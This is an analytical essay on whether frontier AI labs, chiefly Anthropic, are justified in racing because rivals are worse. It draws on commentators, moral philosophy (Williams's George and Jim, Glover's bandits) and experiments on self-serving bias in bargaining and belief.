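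According to IT之家, Zarkesh thought it dismissive that Amodei gave OpenAI's disclosure a single sentence in an essay about slowing down. One sentence may be about right for a measure that Zarkesh himself calls very rough. But he has a point that a company can't easily lead by example once it has alienated the people it hopes to influence, and the race to the top works only if rivals choose to copy Anthropic. He wants Amodei and Altman to talk to each other more, and he urges his former colleagues to meet people elsewhere in the industry. He also thinks the case for Anthropic's existence no longer needs a pessimistic view of its competitors, since the company is now well placed to influence how AI develops. Faisal reports, citing Business Insider, that Anthropic declined to comment on the letter.

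### Money, standing and the wish to be good

The financial stakes for the people making these judgements have grown quickly. Investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion in September 2023, when it first promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026). It withdrew the promise in February 2026, the month it raised money at a valuation of $380 billion. In May it raised more at $965 billion, and on 1 June it confirmed that it had filed draft papers for a public sale of shares. By early December Faisal was calling it "newly public". At the May valuation, an employee with 0.01% of the company would have held shares worth $96.5 million on paper.

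Tech Trenches, a personal blog whose author is openly disappointed in Anthropic, does not claim that the company's rising valuation caused the change of policy. That caution is sensible, because Anthropic's models became much more capable over the same years, which made the promise much more likely to restrict the company. Even a company with no interest in money might have found it uncomfortable at about the same time. The blogger accepts Kaplan's logic and says that "no one had to lie", but he is bothered that the safest commitment in the industry could not survive once it became a disadvantage.

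Money can still bias people's judgement when they aren't consciously acting for money. Someone deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, or whether a rival is really so reckless, may find that one answer would halve the value of their savings. They may scrutinise that answer more closely without thinking about their savings. Going public makes this worse because the company then has shareholders to satisfy every quarter. But it also helps, since Fortune points out that both Anthropic and OpenAI must disclose their risks, perhaps even existential ones, in the documents they give investors. Those documents carry legal liability, which press interviews mostly don't.

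The obvious defence is that Anthropic has repeatedly turned down money. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), summarises the costly decisions Amodei listed in his reply to Nathan Calvin, including refusing to sell to companies based in China, filtering very aggressively for biological dangers, clashing with the Department of War, and giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Amodei pointed out that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each, though Mowshowitz doesn't think any were nefarious schemes.

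These sacrifices are good evidence against the idea that Anthropic simply maximises profit, but weaker evidence about bias, because all of them left the company in the race. Refusing Chinese customers costs revenue, but it doesn't require anybody at Anthropic to conclude that the company should not be building frontier models. Staff who reached that conclusion would lose their shares, their jobs and their picture of themselves together, so it is the conclusion they are most likely to avoid through motivated reasoning. Delaying the next large training run comes closest to testing whether they could reach it, and Zarkesh rightly gives Anthropic credit for that.

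Developers' self-image may matter more than the money. Zarkesh says that people whose identities are rooted in altruism find it extraordinarily uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. Someone who took a job for the salary can admit that the company does harm and still think the salary was good, but for someone who took it to save the world, the same admission undermines the reason for taking the job.

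Ivan Vendrov (2026), in *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, extends this into a theory of the whole company. Vendrov worked at Anthropic about three years before he wrote the essay. He thinks that people there will generally do whatever increases the company's power, as long as they don't look like villains, or at least look "not worse than Sam Altman". He says they want to look good to themselves, to each other, to the thinkers they admire and to history, and make serious sacrifices for it, rather than sending empty signals to fool the public. He also says that many individuals there are wholeheartedly pursuing the good, but argues that thousands of people can coordinate only around a very short message, such as "we are the good guys".

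On this account, Anthropic's standard is easy to meet because it is relative. If OpenAI becomes more reckless, Anthropic can relax somewhat and still be the more responsible company. Vendrov compares this to defending the invasion of Iraq on the ground that Saddam Hussein's regime was much worse.

Vendrov's theory has two weaknesses. The first is his evidence, since he left Anthropic when it was far smaller, and he says he imagined the scene in which the founders decide in a dusty tent that nobody else could do it. The second is that it's hard to see what behaviour would count against the theory, because it can explain selfish acts as seeking power and sacrifices as protecting the company's image of itself. A company that cares deeply about being good would do nearly all the same things as one that cares deeply about seeming good to itself. They should act differently when doing good would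 make them look bad to the people they admire, but Vendrov gives no example of that.

The wish to feel good about oneself also influences people who leave AI companies. A researcher who resigns over safety gives up money, but gains attention and can be seen as courageous. Mowshowitz writes admiringly about such people, and New York Magazine featured several of them in a cover story. This doesn't make them wrong, but a sceptic about developers' motives has to be equally sceptical about theirs.

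### Colleagues who agree and colleagues who leave

A person who suspects himself of bias would normally ask someone else. At a frontier lab, the nearest people to ask are clever, informed and well-meaning, but they have the same job, and Zarkesh found that biases are particularly hard to recognise among people who share them. IT之家 reports that he called Anthropic's culture a hive mind while he still worked there, but did not realise at the time that its distrust of others in the industry might be making enemies of them.

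Agreement among many people adds little evidence when their errors have common causes. Suppose a thousand colleagues each estimate how dangerous a rival is, and half of the variance in their errors comes from things they share, such as essays, lunch conversations and the company's founding story. Averaging their estimates cancels the individual errors but not the shared ones, so the result is no more accurate than the average of two people whose errors are unrelated. To someone inside the company, though, it feels as if a thousand intelligent people have checked the answer.

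Zarkesh's own remedy, talking to outsiders, brings in people who have errors too, though different ones. Employees of other labs have their own reasons to think that Anthropic is too suspicious of them, and journalists tend to like a former insider with doubts. His view changed in a direction his new company would have encouraged, just as his old view had suited his old company.

Agreement among colleagues also grows because people who disagree leave. Suppose a lab has 100 employees, of whom 60 accept the company's reasons for racing and 40 doubt them. Each year 30% of the doubters and 5% of the believers quit, and nobody changes their mind. After three years about 51 believers and 14 doubters remain, so support for the company's reasons has risen from 60% to 79%, although the arguments for them are no better. If the lab replaces the people who left with applicants drawn to its mission, support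 rises further.

Part of Scott Alexander's worry about careful employees quitting was that the remaining workforce becomes a little more confident. Some recent departures fit this pattern. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, left in 2026 and wrote of "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* reports that he had seen this difficulty in himself, in the organisation and in society. By September, according to Fortune, former employees were asking their old colleagues to consider whether they wanted to keep working on something that could cause a catastrophe. Anyone they persuade to leave adds to the effect Alexander described.

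The size of the effect depends on how many doubters leave, and Zarkesh says that not many people leave Anthropic. If only 10% of the doubters in the example quit each year, support rises from 60% to 64%. Who joins may matter more, since Zarkesh believes that Anthropic chooses altruistic people, and people who thought the enterprise was wrong would mostly not apply.

There are also signs that many doubters stayed and kept quiet. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Mowshowitz thinks this set off a "preference cascade", in which people start to voice an opinion they had held privately because others have voiced it. If some of those people still work at the labs, then selection had not removed them, and outsiders saw more agreement than there was. That would bode better for the labs' judgement than if all the staff were true believers,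 provided that managers now hear the doubts.

When people who stop believing in an AI lab's reasons for existing leave, agreement among the remaining staff gives outsiders little confirmation of those reasons. But this selection doesn't show that the remaining staff are mistaken. A hospital loses the doctors who stop believing in medicine, and its other doctors are still right to prescribe antibiotics.

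### What a claim of necessity demands

Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI. In November 2026, he argued that a lab that claims to race out of necessity should do far more to change the circumstances that create the necessity.

The argument is useful because it doesn't depend on knowing anyone's private motives. Someone who says he has no choice implies that he would choose differently if he could, so he should be working very hard to get that choice. A man who drives drunk because his wife is in labour and no ambulance will come has a fair excuse, but only if he rang for the ambulance. If he likes driving drunk and rang once without waiting for an answer, people will reasonably suspect that he was glad of the excuse.

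Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in early 2026, gave critics material for this complaint. It set out the dangers of AI at length, but Mowshowitz objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei ended by affirming the race, on the ground that others would go ahead regardless, and ruled out trying to do much about it. Mowshowitz also thought Amodei had caricatured people who were more worried and wanted stronger measures. By Soares's standard, if others going ahead is the whole justification for racing, getting them to stop should be one of the company's top priorities. Attacking the people who are attempting this is hard to reconcile with that priority.

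The record since then is mixed. Anthropic drafted a bill and shared it with Congress, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports Calvin's complaint that it would override significant parts of state law and set "an enormously high bar" for the government to block a dangerous system. Mowshowitz found the draft stronger than a competing bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. On the other hand, Amodei has since asked for a law that could stop his own company's training runs, and Anthropic has unilaterally delayed one of them. In September he proposed pacing the whole industry, and by Mowshowitz's account in early December, Anthropic had taken steps of its own towards the legislation he wants.

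Anthropic's supporters could also say that only a leading company can supply what Soares asks for. Governments listen to Amodei because Anthropic is at the frontier, so racing helps the company try to end the race. This is a reasonable reply, but it means a company must win under the current circumstances before it can try to change them. A company can always say that it needs a little more influence before it asks for a real sacrifice.

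### "We are the good guys"

Vitalik Buterin objects to the form of the reasoning. In his reply to Alexander, he compared Plan C, in which the careful companies race to build a lead and spend it on safety at the end, with a post by an American technology entrepreneur. He called the post "openly domineering and jingoistic" and Alexander's plan wise and carefully considered, but argued that both rest on much the same reasoning: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, and so we should build it fast, to have room to do the necessary good things before the bad guys become truly dangerous.

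He drew his standard from Alexander's own earlier essays. Alexander had distinguished asymmetric weapons, which work better for people who are right, from symmetric ones, which work equally well for anyone. Logical debate is asymmetric, at least in good conditions, because true claims are easier to support. Violence is symmetric, because bad people can punch just as hard. A race for computing power looks symmetric, because the chips run as fast for a careless company as for a careful one. Buterin adds that both sides in an average conflict may have equally valid claims to know they are right. In such a world, he says, forcing one's own idea of justice on everyone else "starts looking indistinguishable from selfishness".

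The comparison is unfair to Alexander in some respects. He wants a worldwide pause first, and an entrepreneur who wants America to dominate presumably doesn't. Plan C also includes a point at which the winners stop to make the system safe. And an argument can have true premises even if another argument of the same form has false ones. For example, "We are the good guys, so we must win" was a sound enough argument in 1941 for some of the countries that used it.

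But the argument's shared form does make its conclusion weaker evidence. If five companies each sincerely believe that they are the most careful, at least four of them are wrong. To show that it is the exception, a company needs evidence other than its conviction, such as its safety practices or its readiness to accept outside checks. Anthropic does have evidence of this kind. Mowshowitz finds a much greater sense of understanding and responsibility among its technical staff than at other labs, though he thinks their appreciation of the problems is still "woefully insufficient". The most careful company could still be far too careless to build the technology.

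Buterin claims only medium confidence in his argument, and it has a gap that Alexander's supporters will notice. He asks people to treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. A company that follows this rule would stop racing, since it would be better for everyone to stop than for everyone to race. But some competitors won't follow the rule, and as he states it, the rule doesn't cover what a careful company should do about them.

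## Whether building frontier AI breaks a moral rule

Someone who accepts the corrupted-hardware argument needs a moral rule to follow, and no traditional rule clearly covers training a larger AI model. Vitalik Buterin's proposed rule leaves open what to do about competitors who won't follow it. So a critic of the labs has to find a more specific rule for each action the labs excuse by pointing to a worse actor.

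### Promises, power and imposed risk

The rule is clearest when a company drops a safeguard that it promised to keep. Almost everyone agrees that people should keep promises and should not deceive those who rely on them, and this was so long before anyone had money in AI. Outsiders can also check whether a company has kept the rule by comparing what it promised with what it did. The worse-actor argument is a poor excuse here, because a company that promises to stop under certain conditions, without waiting for others to agree, has made a promise that covers the case where its rivals carry on. If their carrying on released the company, the promise would bind it only when keeping it was easy.

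A company can weaken a safeguard without breaking a promise, though. It promises less when its published policy reserves the right to change than when it makes an unconditional commitment, and if it announces a change openly, it has not lied about it. An engineer who took a job because of the old policy may still feel wronged. Companies also have many safeguards they never promised to anyone, and a critic who opposes dropping one of those has to object to the danger itself.

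The candidate rule on gathering power is that nobody should seize control that others cannot hold them to account for. People have applied it to generals and presidents for centuries, but it is harder to apply to a company. Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, ask why firms that stand to gain from moving first should decide when a capability is too dangerous to release. Governments increasingly depend on computing systems whose owners, unlike governments, can't be removed by voters. The same article acknowledges that technology companies are not replacing the state and that the change is subtler. Because this dependence grows without a clear date like that of a coup, it's hard to say when a company that keeps winning customers has broken the rule.

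Critics of building frontier AI apply the rule that nobody should impose a grave risk on people who have not agreed to it. Jacob Coxon appealed to something like this rule when he resigned from Anthropic. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* reports that he accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", meaning that they were putting other people's lives at risk.

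However, everyone imposes some risk on strangers without asking. A driver's chance of killing someone on an ordinary trip is well under one in a million, and nobody thinks drivers need every pedestrian's consent. So the rule can forbid only risks that are large or that bring the people exposed no fair share of the benefit. Scott Alexander puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%, which is large by any standard, yet he defends staying in the race. He and the developers he defends can accept that the risk is grave and still deny that a careful lab imposes it. They argue that if others will build the technology regardless, the careful lab may be making everyone safer. Whether the lab breaks the rule then depends on what would happen if it did not act.

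### The argument about murder

Two commenters on LessWrong argued this point at length under posts by Mikhail Samin criticising Anthropic. One, the critic, thought it wrong to race towards a likely extinction, even if the arithmetic seemed to favour it in a particular case. The other, the defender, declined to defend Anthropic's actual conduct and argued only that some plan of that kind could be right.

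Both thought that results matter in the end. The critic wanted firm rules because people can't work out all the consequences of what they do, which would be true even of people with no bias. In his example, an assassin is about to kill two people and offers to spare one if you kill the other yourself. If you accept, one fewer person dies, but a court should still convict you of murder. He thought that if a civilisation wiped itself out by racing to build such a machine, the most natural place to have drawn the line would be at building it and competing to be first.

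The defender replied that the rule against murder works because nearly everyone accepts it, so each murder damages an agreement that protects us all. AI companies, he argued, have no such agreement to damage. He also pointed out that people suspend the rule in extreme conditions. He thought it just for Allied soldiers to kill Nazi soldiers, and he did not want countries to give up their nuclear weapons unilaterally, though he disliked the weapons.

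The critic asked the defender whether he would start murdering or lying if the people around him did, and if not, why "do not race toward an extinction-level event" should have an exception because others are racing. The defender answered that the cases differ because a person you decide not to kill lives, whereas if a lab decides not to build advanced AI, somebody else may build it and everyone may die anyway.

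The critic argued by analogy that if several people are planning to murder a man called Bob, that doesn't entitle you to murder him by a method slightly less likely to work. The defender instead offered the analogy of a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient with a deadly illness.

Bob's case leaves out the possibility that a new attempt replaces someone else's. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two people are each about to try to kill him, each with a 50% chance of success. His chance of surviving both is 25%. If you add an attempt of your own with a 40% chance of success, his chance of surviving falls to 15%. If you replace one of the other two, it rises to 30%. Whether a careful lab adds an attempt or replaces one is a factual question about the industry. Most people would still call you a murderer in the second case, but largely because you were trying to kill Bob,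 and the labs are not trying to kill anyone.

The surgeon's case has the opposite fault, because the patient has agreed to the operation. The critic noted that a surgeon who operates on a sick stranger without permission and kills him can expect the family to sue or prosecute. Doctors sometimes operate without asking in an emergency, but only when the patient can't answer, and the public can answer through its governments, however slowly and badly. The defender's example of governments that took risks with vaccines during the Covid pandemic doesn't remove this difficulty. He anticipated the objection that voters choose governments but not Anthropic, and replied that vaccine manufacturers took part too. But the manufacturers were helping carry out a policy that governments had chosen, and an AI company that decides for itself how much risk everyone should bear has no similar authority.

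The two disagreed less than the length of their exchange suggests. The defender said that a lone developer who could end the danger by stopping would be highly reckless to carry on. He therefore accepted something like the critic's rule, but wanted an exception for cases where a bad outcome is realistically likely anyway and a person believes he can make it less likely, even after allowing for cognitive biases and overconfidence. Yudkowsky distrusted this kind of correction. The critic also said of inevitability that a general who claims war is coming whatever anyone does, and that the only question is how quickly it ends, will never hold himself responsible for starting it.

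The defender's best remaining argument was that our moral rules grew up in ordinary conditions and may not work for machines that could end the world. The critic replied that people find ethical lines in new situations all the time, such as the one against running fake accounts on an internet forum. That shows a new rule is possible, but not that a rule against building frontier AI gives good results when others won't follow it.

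Zvi Mowshowitz reached a position between theirs. He fully rejects the excuse that doing something evil is fine because someone else would do it otherwise. Alexander had compared working on frontier AI with using it, and Mowshowitz was appalled that anyone would equate building something that might kill everyone with the tiny economic effect of one person's subscription. He called building it "rather deontologically evil", meaning that it breaks a moral rule whatever its results. But he is not a deontologist, and he allowed that someone might weigh the harms and benefits and decide to build it anyway, so long as they didn't pretend it was innocent. He thinks a developer needs "a damn good reason" to continue, so he treats the rule as a strong presumption that could in principle be overcome.

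### George and the keener chemist

The replacement excuse is that doing a wrong is acceptable because someone else would do it anyway. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a sympathetic example of it in *Against Utilitarianism*, a selection from his *A critique of utilitarianism* (1973). George has just earned a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older chemist answers that the laboratory will carry on without him and that, if he refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

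A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total effect on everyone's welfare, would think it obvious that George should take the job. Williams doubted this. He thought the utilitarian had left out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. On that idea, if George refuses and the keener man makes a deadlier gas, the special responsibility for it is the keener man's. Pomona College's course notes *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) call the utilitarian's contrary doctrine by its usual name, negative responsibility.

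Williams's reason for letting George refuse differs from Yudkowsky's. Williams's point about responsibility would apply even if George had calculated perfectly. Someone relying on the corrupted-hardware argument would instead doubt the calculation, because George badly needs the salary that comes with the job. That doubt would mostly disappear if a disinterested committee checked the calculation and agreed with it.

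In one respect, George's case for accepting the job is also better than a frontier lab's case for building AI, because he would do good by working more slowly than the keener chemist who would otherwise take it. Anthropic's strategy requires it to keep up with the fastest labs, as if George had promised to outdo that chemist to gain more say over how the army used the gas. But a careful lab hopes to prevent the disaster altogether, while George can only slow the weapons down. Someone who thinks that hope is realistic has a stronger reason to accept the work than George had.

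Williams also considered whether the example George sets might change the utilitarian's answer, and thought it wouldn't, because George's decision is not public enough to influence anyone. A frontier lab's decision is very public, and Williams observed that a precedent can have real effects even when the people following it are confused and their situation is quite different. A careless developer can repeat "someone worse will build it" as easily as a careful one, so a lab that acts on the argument also has to count the companies that will copy it with less justification.

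### Whether it makes no difference

In a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, defended the view that only consequences matter. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) summarises the paper. Glover held that an act which truly makes no difference is not wrong, so he would let some people use the replacement excuse. But he thought people claim to make no difference far more often than they are entitled to.

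One of their mistakes is what he called a size illusion. Someone sees that his donation won't end a famine and concludes that it won't matter to anyone, though it could save a life. A lab makes the same mistake if it concludes that its stopping would change nothing because it would not end the race. Without that lab, everyone might have a few more months to work on safety. Mowshowitz thinks racing obviously uses up some valuable time, and that people should be arguing about how much and what it is worth.

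In Glover's other example, bandits steal lunch from a village. On their first raid, each bandit eats one villager's plateful. A week later they have scruples, so each takes one bean from each of a hundred plates. Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) quotes Glover's description of them leaving "pleased to have done no harm", since nobody notices the loss of one bean, but the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that when many people's contributions add up to a harm, each is responsible for a share of it, which here is a hundred beans.

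Every published method, chip order and new competitor probably speeds up the AI race a little, and each company can honestly say that it doesn't notice its own effect. Glover treated sharp thresholds differently, because once a candidate has a majority, further votes for him change nothing. A defender of racing could say that catastrophe has a threshold too, since one dangerous system is enough and a second adds no deaths. But that argument only helps if the first system is certain to arrive and certain to be fatal. While there is a fair chance that nobody builds one, each extra company that tries makes that chance smaller.

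Some philosophers don't accept that an act is excused because it makes no difference to the outcome. Katz, writing about consumers in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, argues that a purchase can contribute to a harm even when the harm would have happened without it. If two gunmen fire fatal shots at the same moment, both have helped to kill the victim, though he would have died if only one had fired. Katz adds that this doesn't explain why a shopper should avoid making such a tiny contribution. A company spending hundreds of billions of dollars can't claim that its contribution is tiny.

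Glover was also unimpressed by the question "what if everyone did that?", because the answer depends on how one describes the act. Imagining everyone lying is different from imagining everyone lying to prevent a murder. The LessWrong commenters had this problem without naming it. A rule against "building a machine that may kill everyone" looks obvious, but a rule against "building such a machine more safely than the people who would otherwise build it first" looks foolish. Neither description is false, but the corrupted-hardware argument gives some reason to prefer the shorter one, since the person who wants to do the act is usually the one who adds the qualification.

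Near the end of his paper, Glover discusses a worry much like Yudkowsky's. If people believed that harmful-looking acts are fine whenever they make no difference, they would justify terrible behaviour with bad arguments that it makes no difference. Psychologists can look for this tendency in experiments. One solution is esoteric morality, in which only a few people learn the true principle and everyone else keeps the simple rule. This would help little in AI, because the few people who could use the excuse on a large scale are the ones running the labs.

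### The victims of stopping

Keeping a rule can also lead to deaths. If a careful lab stops, and a careless one takes its place and builds a system that kills everyone, the careful lab's former staff will have kept their rule without preventing those deaths. The defender on LessWrong thought the moral difference between acting and standing aside no longer applies when disaster is likely even if one does nothing.

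In another of Williams's cases, Jim, a visitor to a small South American town, finds soldiers about to shoot twenty Indians as a warning to protesters. The captain offers him, as an honoured guest, the privilege of killing one. If he accepts, the other nineteen go free. If he refuses, a man named Pedro will shoot all twenty. The captives and the other villagers beg him to accept. Williams allowed that someone might decide Jim should shoot, and questioned only whether that was *obviously* right. Refusing could look squeamish, as if Jim cared more about keeping his hands clean than about saving nineteen lives.

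Jim's case is persuasive because he knows what Pedro will do, can see the twenty men and hear what they want, and gains nothing by shooting. A lab can only forecast what its rivals will do, and it stands to gain a great deal. Most of the people it puts at risk have never been asked. Its attempt to prevent the catastrophe could also cause it, whereas Jim can't kill the other nineteen by accepting. The people who would be harmed if the lab stopped therefore deserve weight in proportion to how likely it is that a worse developer would take over and fail where the careful one would have succeeded. That likelihood is well short of Jim's certainty, but it could still be enough to justify building.

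*The Sniper and the Psychopath* (MacIntosh 2022), a defense of the arms industry, states this reply more exactly. It proposes that people in the industry should follow its ordinary ethical codes unless doing so would commit or permit a larger harm to the values at stake. The word "permit" lets a developer claim the exception, because a company that stops may permit a worse one to win. But MacIntosh thinks that justified exceptions are very rare, because other people benefit so much from being able to rely on someone who follows the codes. If several rival companies each claim the exception against the others, it is no longer rare, and nobody can rely on any of them.

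The reply also works best against a permanent stop. Under Irving's conditional pause, the people whom a permanent stop might endanger would face only a delay. A developer who says that people would die if it stopped still has to explain why that rules out a three-month pause to see who joins.

### What is left without a rule against building

None of this establishes a rule against building that the defender must accept. Mowshowitz's presumption is easier to defend than an outright ban, but its defense still depends partly on whether the careful lab adds to the risk or takes a worse lab's place. Suppose, then, that a critic gives up the rule altogether.

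Much of the corrupted-hardware argument is still true in that case, and a developer's sense that he is the right person to build AI would still be weak evidence that he is. But he would have no rule to follow instead, and distrusting himself wouldn't tell him whether to build or stop. He would have to compare the risks again and lower the estimates that favour him, such as how much safer his lab is than its rivals, though the argument doesn't establish by how much. If he lowered them a lot, had people with nothing to gain check the result, and still found it better to stay in the race, he could stay without ignoring anything Yudkowsky said.

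Even if a lab may build frontier AI, the rules about promises, deception and power still apply, so the lab isn't free to mislead regulators about the AI or use it to escape their control. If the worse-actor argument justifies being in the race, it has to justify each of those acts separately, and the critic does have a rule against them.

Where morality provides no rule, a developer can make one by promising, before money and pressure are involved, to stop under stated conditions. A company that later withdraws this promise because a rival is moving faster has violated the rule against breaking promises, which hardly anyone disputes. It has also gone back to relying on its own judgement when that judgement is least reliable.

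## What experiments show about self-serving moral judgement

Economists and psychologists have tried to measure how much self-interest distorts people's judgement. They usually give one group of volunteers a personal stake in believing something, give a similar group no such stake, and compare what the two groups come to believe. Most of the volunteers are students, and most of the sums are small. But researchers can assign the stake at random, so any difference between the groups must come from the stake or from chance. Nobody can do that with the founders of an AI company, who chose their own stake.

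### Knowing one's side before reading the facts

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues had volunteers play the two sides in a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Everyone read the same case materials and then tried to agree on a settlement. If a pair failed, a judge's decision fixed the amount and both sides paid extra costs, so each had a reason to compromise. Some volunteers learned which side they were on before reading the materials, and others only afterwards. About 28% of the pairs who knew their side beforehand failed to settle, compared with about 6% of the others.

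Both groups knew their side by the time they bargained, so both had the same reason to argue hard. They differed only in whether they knew it while reading the case. A plaintiff who knows her role as she reads notices the driver's mistakes and comes away sincerely thinking that any fair judge would agree with her. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) had also found that negotiators' ideas of a fair outcome favoured their own side, in two earlier experiments where failing to agree set off a strike that cost both sides money.

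The lawsuit result has held up only in part. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Fewer pairs again settled when they knew their side first, but the effect was much smaller. Of the hypotheses the researchers compared, the hypothesis of no effect explained the new data best by a wide margin. They still counted the replication as a success, which seems generous. They also found that the whole effect of knowing one's side came from how people weighed the legal arguments. An AI researcher who joins a lab and then reads about its rivals' safety records is in the position of the volunteers who knew their side first, since she too has to decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence.

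In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Babcock and Loewenstein reviewed this work and added evidence from pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The two sides disagreed about which other districts were comparable to their own, and each tended to name districts whose salaries supported its position. These negotiators were experienced and bargained for months over real money, so they are a better match for executives than students are. But they weren't randomly assigned to sides, and either side may have named convenient districts as a tactic without believing they were comparable.

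Babcock and Loewenstein also reported that bargainers can overcome some of the bias. Telling volunteers about it beforehand hardly helped, apparently because they assumed it affected the other side. Asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better, and nearly all of the pairs who did so settled. Yudkowsky was therefore right to doubt that a person can correct for a bias just by knowing about it, but a lab could ask its staff to spend an afternoon listing the weaknesses in its case for racing before they make a decision that depends on it.

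### Thinking worse of a partner one can take from

The lawsuit volunteers were judging what they themselves deserved, whereas a lab that races because its rivals are dangerous is relying on a belief about other people. Zarkesh worried that Anthropic has an incentive to keep that belief pessimistic. In *Conveniently Upset* (2015), Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues tested for such an incentive with what they called a corruption game.

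In the researchers' preferred version of an experiment in Argentina, two players started with ten tokens each. One of them, the allocator, could move tokens between the two accounts. At the same time, her partner chose whether to accept a side payment of five pesos, which would cut the value of every token from 1.50 pesos to 0.50. An allocator who thought her partner had taken this bribe could take his tokens with a clearer conscience. Some allocators, chosen at random, could move up to eight tokens, and the others only two. The partners did not know which kind of allocator they faced, so this could not affect their honesty, and the two groups of allocators had no good reason to hold different beliefs about it.

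Of the allocators who could take up to eight tokens, 85% thought their partner had accepted the bribe, compared with 48% of those who could take only two. They also took far more, 6.6 tokens on average against 1.4. The allocators who could take eight had more to gain from thinking badly of their partner, and they did so without learning anything new about him. A lab is in a similar position if it gains more from racing the worse its rivals are.

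Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber (2019), in *On Self-Serving Strategic Beliefs*, repeated the game in Switzerland with 106 allocators and found the same gap. They also paid 55 people who had no part in the game to guess how the partners had behaved. On average, these outsiders guessed that 46% of partners had taken the bribe, and 42% actually had. Allocators who could take eight tokens guessed 47%, while those who could take only two guessed 33%. The allocators with the most to gain from cynicism were thus about as accurate as the outsiders, and those with little to gain were too trusting. The original Argentine data show the same pattern, with guesses of 64% and 48% against a true figure of 66%.

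Ging-Jehli and colleagues suggest that people like to think well of someone they are sharing with, and that this overly favorable view fades when they can take from him. If so, Anthropic's staff could have grown more suspicious of OpenAI because suspicion serves their interests and still have reached a fair view of it. To show that the staff are wrong, critics would need to compare their beliefs with OpenAI's conduct, since the incentive alone does not establish an error.

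Two other teams have tried to reproduce the effect. Ahumada, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors*, ran the game in Pittsburgh. Verrina (2023), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, ran an earlier version in Cologne, replacing terms that made the bribe sound corrupt with neutral wording. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often allocators with the greater power to take said their own partner had accepted the side payment. The Pittsburgh figure comes from a regression, and the others are simple differences.

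| Study | Allocators | Extra suspicion among those who could take eight | Partners who really took the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di Tella and colleagues | 65 | +37 points | 66% |
| Ging-Jehli and colleagues | 106 | +30 points | 42% |
| Ahumada and colleagues | 77 | +22.5 points | 26% |
| Verrina | 59 | −29 points | 80% |

In Pittsburgh the gap was of borderline statistical significance, and the two groups' guesses about partners in general differed by only three points. Ahumada and colleagues had told allocators explicitly that the partner did not know their limit, and they suspect that this made it harder to pretend otherwise. In Cologne the effect went in the opposite direction. Verrina concluded that self-serving beliefs about others in such games "seem to be quite sensitive and hard to capture". A critic of the labs can fairly say that people sometimes form whatever opinion of a rival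 is profitable, but not that they always do.

### Hitting first

Ging-Jehli and colleagues also designed a game that looks more like a race. Two players start with ten chips each. The first player can take as many of the second's chips as she likes, in steps of two. The second can then take chips from her, but he has to spend half a chip for each one he takes, so he cannot retaliate if he has none left. By taking everything, the first player protects herself from retaliation and doubles her money.

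The experiment had eighty players in each role, and another eighty people watched from outside and earned money for accurate guesses. Fifty of the eighty first players took everything. Those fifty expected a partner they left alone to take 8.2 chips from them, while the more restrained first players expected 4.2. The first players as a group expected 6.7 chips, the outsiders expected 6.3, and the second players actually took 5.6, differences that could easily have arisen by chance. It seems that some people are more suspicious than others and act on it, rather than inventing the suspicion as an excuse, and that the chance to strike first did not make the group more suspicious than the outsiders.

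This is the best experimental evidence against the claim that racing corrupts a racer's view of her rival, though a sample of eighty is too small to rule out a bias of about one chip. The second players' behaviour was also bad enough that nobody needed to exaggerate it. When the first player took two chips, second players took back an average of 8.5 out of a possible twelve.

An accurate belief did not make the first players innocent, either. A player who left her partner alone stood to lose 5.6 chips on average. By taking everything, she avoided that loss and gained ten more chips. Players who only wanted to be safe and players who wanted the money made the same move, so the researchers could not tell them apart by watching. Outsiders likewise cannot tell which of these motives a lab has by looking at its purchases of computing power.

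### Excuses that need no false belief

People can also excuse a selfish choice by not finding out how it affects others. In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang, volunteers could take $6 and leave another person $1, or each could get $5. Only about a quarter took the $6. In another version, volunteers could not see what the other person would get unless they pressed a button, which was free. Many did not press it, and where the payoffs were the same as before, 63% took the $6.

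Ahumada and colleagues repeated this experiment with 213 people, with a children's hospital in place of the other person. When the facts were in plain view, 17% took the selfish option, compared with 55% when the facts were one click away. Of the three results they tried to reproduce, this one held up best. For an AI lab, the nearest equivalent to those facts is how much its presence speeds up the race, which nobody has measured. Measuring that would be much harder than clicking a button, so a lab's failure to do it is weaker evidence of avoidance. But a company that employs hundreds of researchers could commission an estimate, and the experiment gives a reason to ask whether it has.

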